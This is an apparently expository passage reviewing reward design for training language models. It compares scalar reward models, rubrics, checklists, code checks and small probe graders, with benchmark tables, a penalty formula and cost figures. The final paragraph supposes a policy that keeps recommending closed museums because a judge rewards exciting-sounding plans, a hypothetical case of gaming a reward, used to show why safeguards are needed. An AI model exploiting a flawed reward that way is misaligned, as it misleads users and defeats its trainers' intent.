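The full model learned from the same communities whose taste it had to predict, an advantage that general-purpose reward models lack. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which introduced WritingPreferenceBench, reports that scalar reward models picked the preferred text only 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, while judges that wrote out their reasoning first reached 81.8%. The gap is smaller in *UniCreative* (2026), where a judge that compares two texts using its own criteria reached 80.7% agreement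 on a creative-writing benchmark. The best discriminative models, a family that includes Bradley–Terry reward models, reached about 78%. Scalar reward models can therefore learn taste, but they probably need comparisons from the audience whose taste they are meant to predict.

Rubrics can still improve a model's writing. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing, from 0.713 to 0.871. The model is also given a rubric before it writes, even after training, and WritingBench grades each text against criteria for the request. The researchers did not compare the rubrics with a scalar reward model.

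Side-by-side comparison helps a great deal in chat but seems to matter less for writing tasks. When Shen and colleagues replaced separate rubric scores with comparisons under each criterion, without changing how they combined the results across criteria, the AlpacaEval score rose from 72.3 to 85.4, but the WritingBench score rose only from 61.8 to 63.7.

### Mixing the signals

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) compares policies trained for creative writing with a scalar reward model, a checklist, or both. The reward model learned from 200,000 pairs of texts compared by people. For the checklist, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct listed the constraints in each request and passed an answer only if it met all of them. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B. "Wins" are against reference texts chosen by experts. ComplexBench tests combinations of constraints.

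| Reward | WritingBench | Wins | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Scalar reward model | 7.05 | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Checklist | 5.73 | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| Scalar reward model with adaptive penalty | 7.34 | 9.3% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| Same, with uninformative groups removed | 7.93 | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

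The scalar reward model improved the policy's writing but made it worse at following instructions. The paper's text gives the policy's WritingBench score as 6.35, not 7.05, which would make the improvement much smaller. Its answers also grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, which makes word limits hard to meet. Training with the checklist made writing worse and improved results on ComplexBench. But the checklist covered only explicit constraints, so its poor writing scores don't show how a rubric about literary quality would do.

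Averaging the two rewards lets good prose make up for a broken rule. The adaptive penalty prevents this by lowering the reward of every rule-breaking answer until it falls below the group's average:

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{n\,(r_{\max}+\gamma)-\sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

Here $\delta$ is the penalty, $n$ is the number of answers, $k$ is the number that break a rule, $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among those, and $\gamma$ is how far below the average their rewards must fall. Suppose three stories score 8, 7 and 4, and the highest-scoring one exceeds the word limit. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is (3 × 9 − 19)/2 = 4. The rewards become 4, 7 and 4, with an average of 5, so training favors only the second story. If every story breaks a rule, no penalty can put them all below the average, and the method discards the group.

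*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* mixes three signals without a trained reward model:

1. Before training, GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt. Another model extracts rules that a program can check, such as length or a required phrase, and turns them into code.
2. During training, a judge marks each criterion "yes", "part" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 or 0. The weighted average is the rubric score $s_r$.
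3. The judge also rates the whole answer from 0 to 10, and dividing by 10 gives the global score $s_g$.
4. The programs check the answer, and the share of checks it passes is the code score $s_c$.
5. A formula combines the three scores:

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

If a prompt has no checkable rules, the formula leaves out $s_c$ and divides by $1+\alpha$. The researchers lower the weight $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps because they expect answers to become too similar in overall quality for the global score to separate them.

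Suppose a Lisbon plan fully meets the budget and vegetarian criteria, partly meets the step-free access criterion, and omits travel times. Its rubric score is 6.5/10, or 0.65. If the judge rates the plan 8/10 overall and it passes one of two code checks, its reward at the start of training is (0.65 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.65. By the end of training, the same plan would get 0.575.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with different parts of this reward, keeping the prompts and training budget the same. They also tried a scalar reward model from the newer Skywork-V2 series.

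| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Scalar reward model (Skywork-V2, 8B) | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Global score | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and global score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, global score and code | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The scalar reward model narrowly beat the rubric on writing but was far behind on exact instructions, much like the older Skywork model in the checklist study. The full mixture scored highest on both tests, though it beat the scalar reward model by only 0.6 points on WritingBench. Testing a mixture of Skywork-V2 and the code checks would also have been useful, since it would need neither rubrics nor a large judge.

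The rubric and the global score complement each other more clearly when used to rank existing answers. On RewardBench 2, the rubric alone was 77.0% accurate, the global score 80.0%, and the two together 84.7%. Adding code raised accuracy by only 0.4 points overall, but it made the reward more dependable for requests with checkable rules. The researchers repeatedly scored the same 16 answers to each of 100 such prompts. With code, the top-ranked answer satisfied every rule 69.5% of the time, compared with 48.0% without it.

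The paper also compares the full mixture with Rubicon-Preview, the rubric-trained model that got worse at following exact instructions. Both started from Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Arena-Hard 2 | Creative Writing v3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 85.4 | 35.9 | 30.6 | 77.3 | 74.4 |
| Rubicon-Preview | 82.7 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 82.1 | 77.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.5 | 39.3 | 38.5 | 82.6 | 79.2 |

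The full mixture improved the starting model on all five tests. Rubicon-Preview used different prompts and training settings, so the mixture may not be the only reason for the difference.

### What each reward costs

Most of the work in using a scalar reward model comes before the chatbot is trained, when people or models compare answers. Tencent's team needed 200,000 labeled pairs, but a developer who downloads an existing reward model can skip this step. During training, the reward model reads each answer once.

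Rubric-based supervision needs no preference data, but every prompt needs its own rubric. *Prompt-Level* reports that generating rubrics for 1,865 prompts with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B took about six hours on 16 GPUs. At that rate, the paper's 13,000 training prompts would take about 670 GPU-hours, as much as training its 7-billion-parameter policy. GPT-5, used through a paid service, finished the 1,865 prompts in about ten minutes. Developers can reuse the rubrics in later runs.

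Grading takes compute for each new set of answers. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, it took 92 hours, or roughly 20 GPU-seconds per instruction for 130,000 instructions with two answers each. Reducing the number of samples per score to five saved time but made the policy less reliable at following constraints about content and situation. Going down to three samples saved only another eight hours.

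Comparing answers takes more computation than scoring them separately. Shen and colleagues count the judging requests for a group of eight answers and the text the judge processed over the whole run.

| Method | Requests per group | Tokens | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rubric scores (best method) | 8 | 0.07 billion | 56.1 |
| Pairs, all criteria in one request | 28 | 0.52 billion | 62.2 |
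| Pairs, one criterion per request | 112 | 2.00 billion | 63.0 |

Asking about all criteria at once keeps most of the benefit and uses about a quarter of the tokens, so it seems the better choice.

A slow judge also delays training. In the *Prompt-Level* experiments, a training step took 313 seconds with programs as the only reward and 563 seconds with a language-model judge. Letting the judge score answers while the policy was still writing others cut this to 449 seconds, and using a faster judge cut it to 337. However, the faster judge was less accurate, with the full mixture scoring 78.1% on RewardBench 2 instead of 85.1%. The judge also needed its own 16 GPUs, as many as the policy used.

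A developer can reduce the cost of grading by training a small model to copy a large grader's verdicts. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B an answer and one criterion, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict GPT-4o's verdict from the model's internal state. On science questions, the probe scored 0.835 on a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. The same model scored 0.443 when it wrote its verdicts, and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.609. The small model's internal state evidently contains useful information that is missing from its written verdicts.

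Training with the probe as the reward raised a policy's rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with the 8-billion-parameter written judge raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. The probe was trained on only about 15,000 verdicts from GPT-4o. But the probe also learns GPT-4o's mistakes, and a policy may eventually write answers unlike any in the probe's training set.

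Other groups have built similar graders. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) distills a 32-billion-parameter grader into an 8-billion-parameter one that judges all criteria in one pass. *VeriFine* (2026), a study of driving tasks, describes a small grader that runs about 300 times faster than its teacher. These graders narrow the compute advantage of scalar reward models. The probe is built like a scalar reward model, with a small layer that turns a language model's internal state into a number, but a developer can change what it measures by changing the criterion in its input.

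### What developers say they use

Technical reports suggest that developers now use rubrics outside research experiments. The *Prompt-Level* paper cites the reports on Kimi K2 (2025), DeepSeek-V4 (2026) and MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) as signs that rubrics, language-model judges and programs all have a role in large-scale training. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was an early example, with its "self-critique rubrics". The paper cites the three reports together, so it doesn't show which signals each developer uses for general chat, or whether any has stopped using scalar reward models.

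In their research papers, Tencent's team kept a scalar reward model for literary quality and added a checklist for constraints, Alibaba's team added programs to a rubric judge, and Meta's team used rubrics with an all-or-nothing reward. The companies' products may use different methods.

### Inspecting and correcting a reward

Anyone who can read a rubric can check its criteria. A doctor can notice that a medical rubric omits drug interactions, and a developer can add that criterion the same day. With a scalar reward model, the doctor would have to compare scores for many pairs of answers to find the same gap. The usual fix is to collect new human feedback and update the model, which Zhang and colleagues describe as costly and slow.

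Nobody will read 130,000 checklists, so a mistake in one may go unnoticed, although a developer can add a criterion to all of them, as the Apple researchers did. A rubric also doesn't show how the grader will apply it. If a company updates the model behind a paid grading service, the verdicts can change even if the criteria don't. For this reason, the *Prompt-Level* researchers used a fixed version of GPT-5 to write their rubrics, and Xie and colleagues recommend local graders partly because other groups can reproduce the results.

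After correcting a reward, the developer still has to retrain any chatbot that has already learned the unwanted behavior, whichever kind of reward it uses. A rubric can reduce the grading needed for retraining when the training answers are fixed, as in DPO, and the grader judged each criterion separately. The old verdicts remain valid, so the grader needs to check only the new criterion. A retrained scalar reward model has to score every answer again, and its scores for answers unrelated to the correction may change. Under GRPO, the policy writes new answers in every run, so the old verdicts can't be reused.

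In a mixture, a new criterion may also be too weak to stop the behavior it penalizes. Suppose a developer adds "recommends no closed museums" to the Lisbon rubric with a weight of 3, bringing the total to 13. Breaking this rule lowers the rubric score by 0.23, but lowers the three-part reward by only 0.08 at the start of training. If the judge rates plans with closed museums three points higher, perhaps because they sound more exciting, the global score adds 0.10 to the reward. The policy then still gains by recommending closed museums. Tencent's adaptive penalty would put such plans below the group's average however well they read, if the grader knows which museums are closed and at least one plan in the group avoids them.
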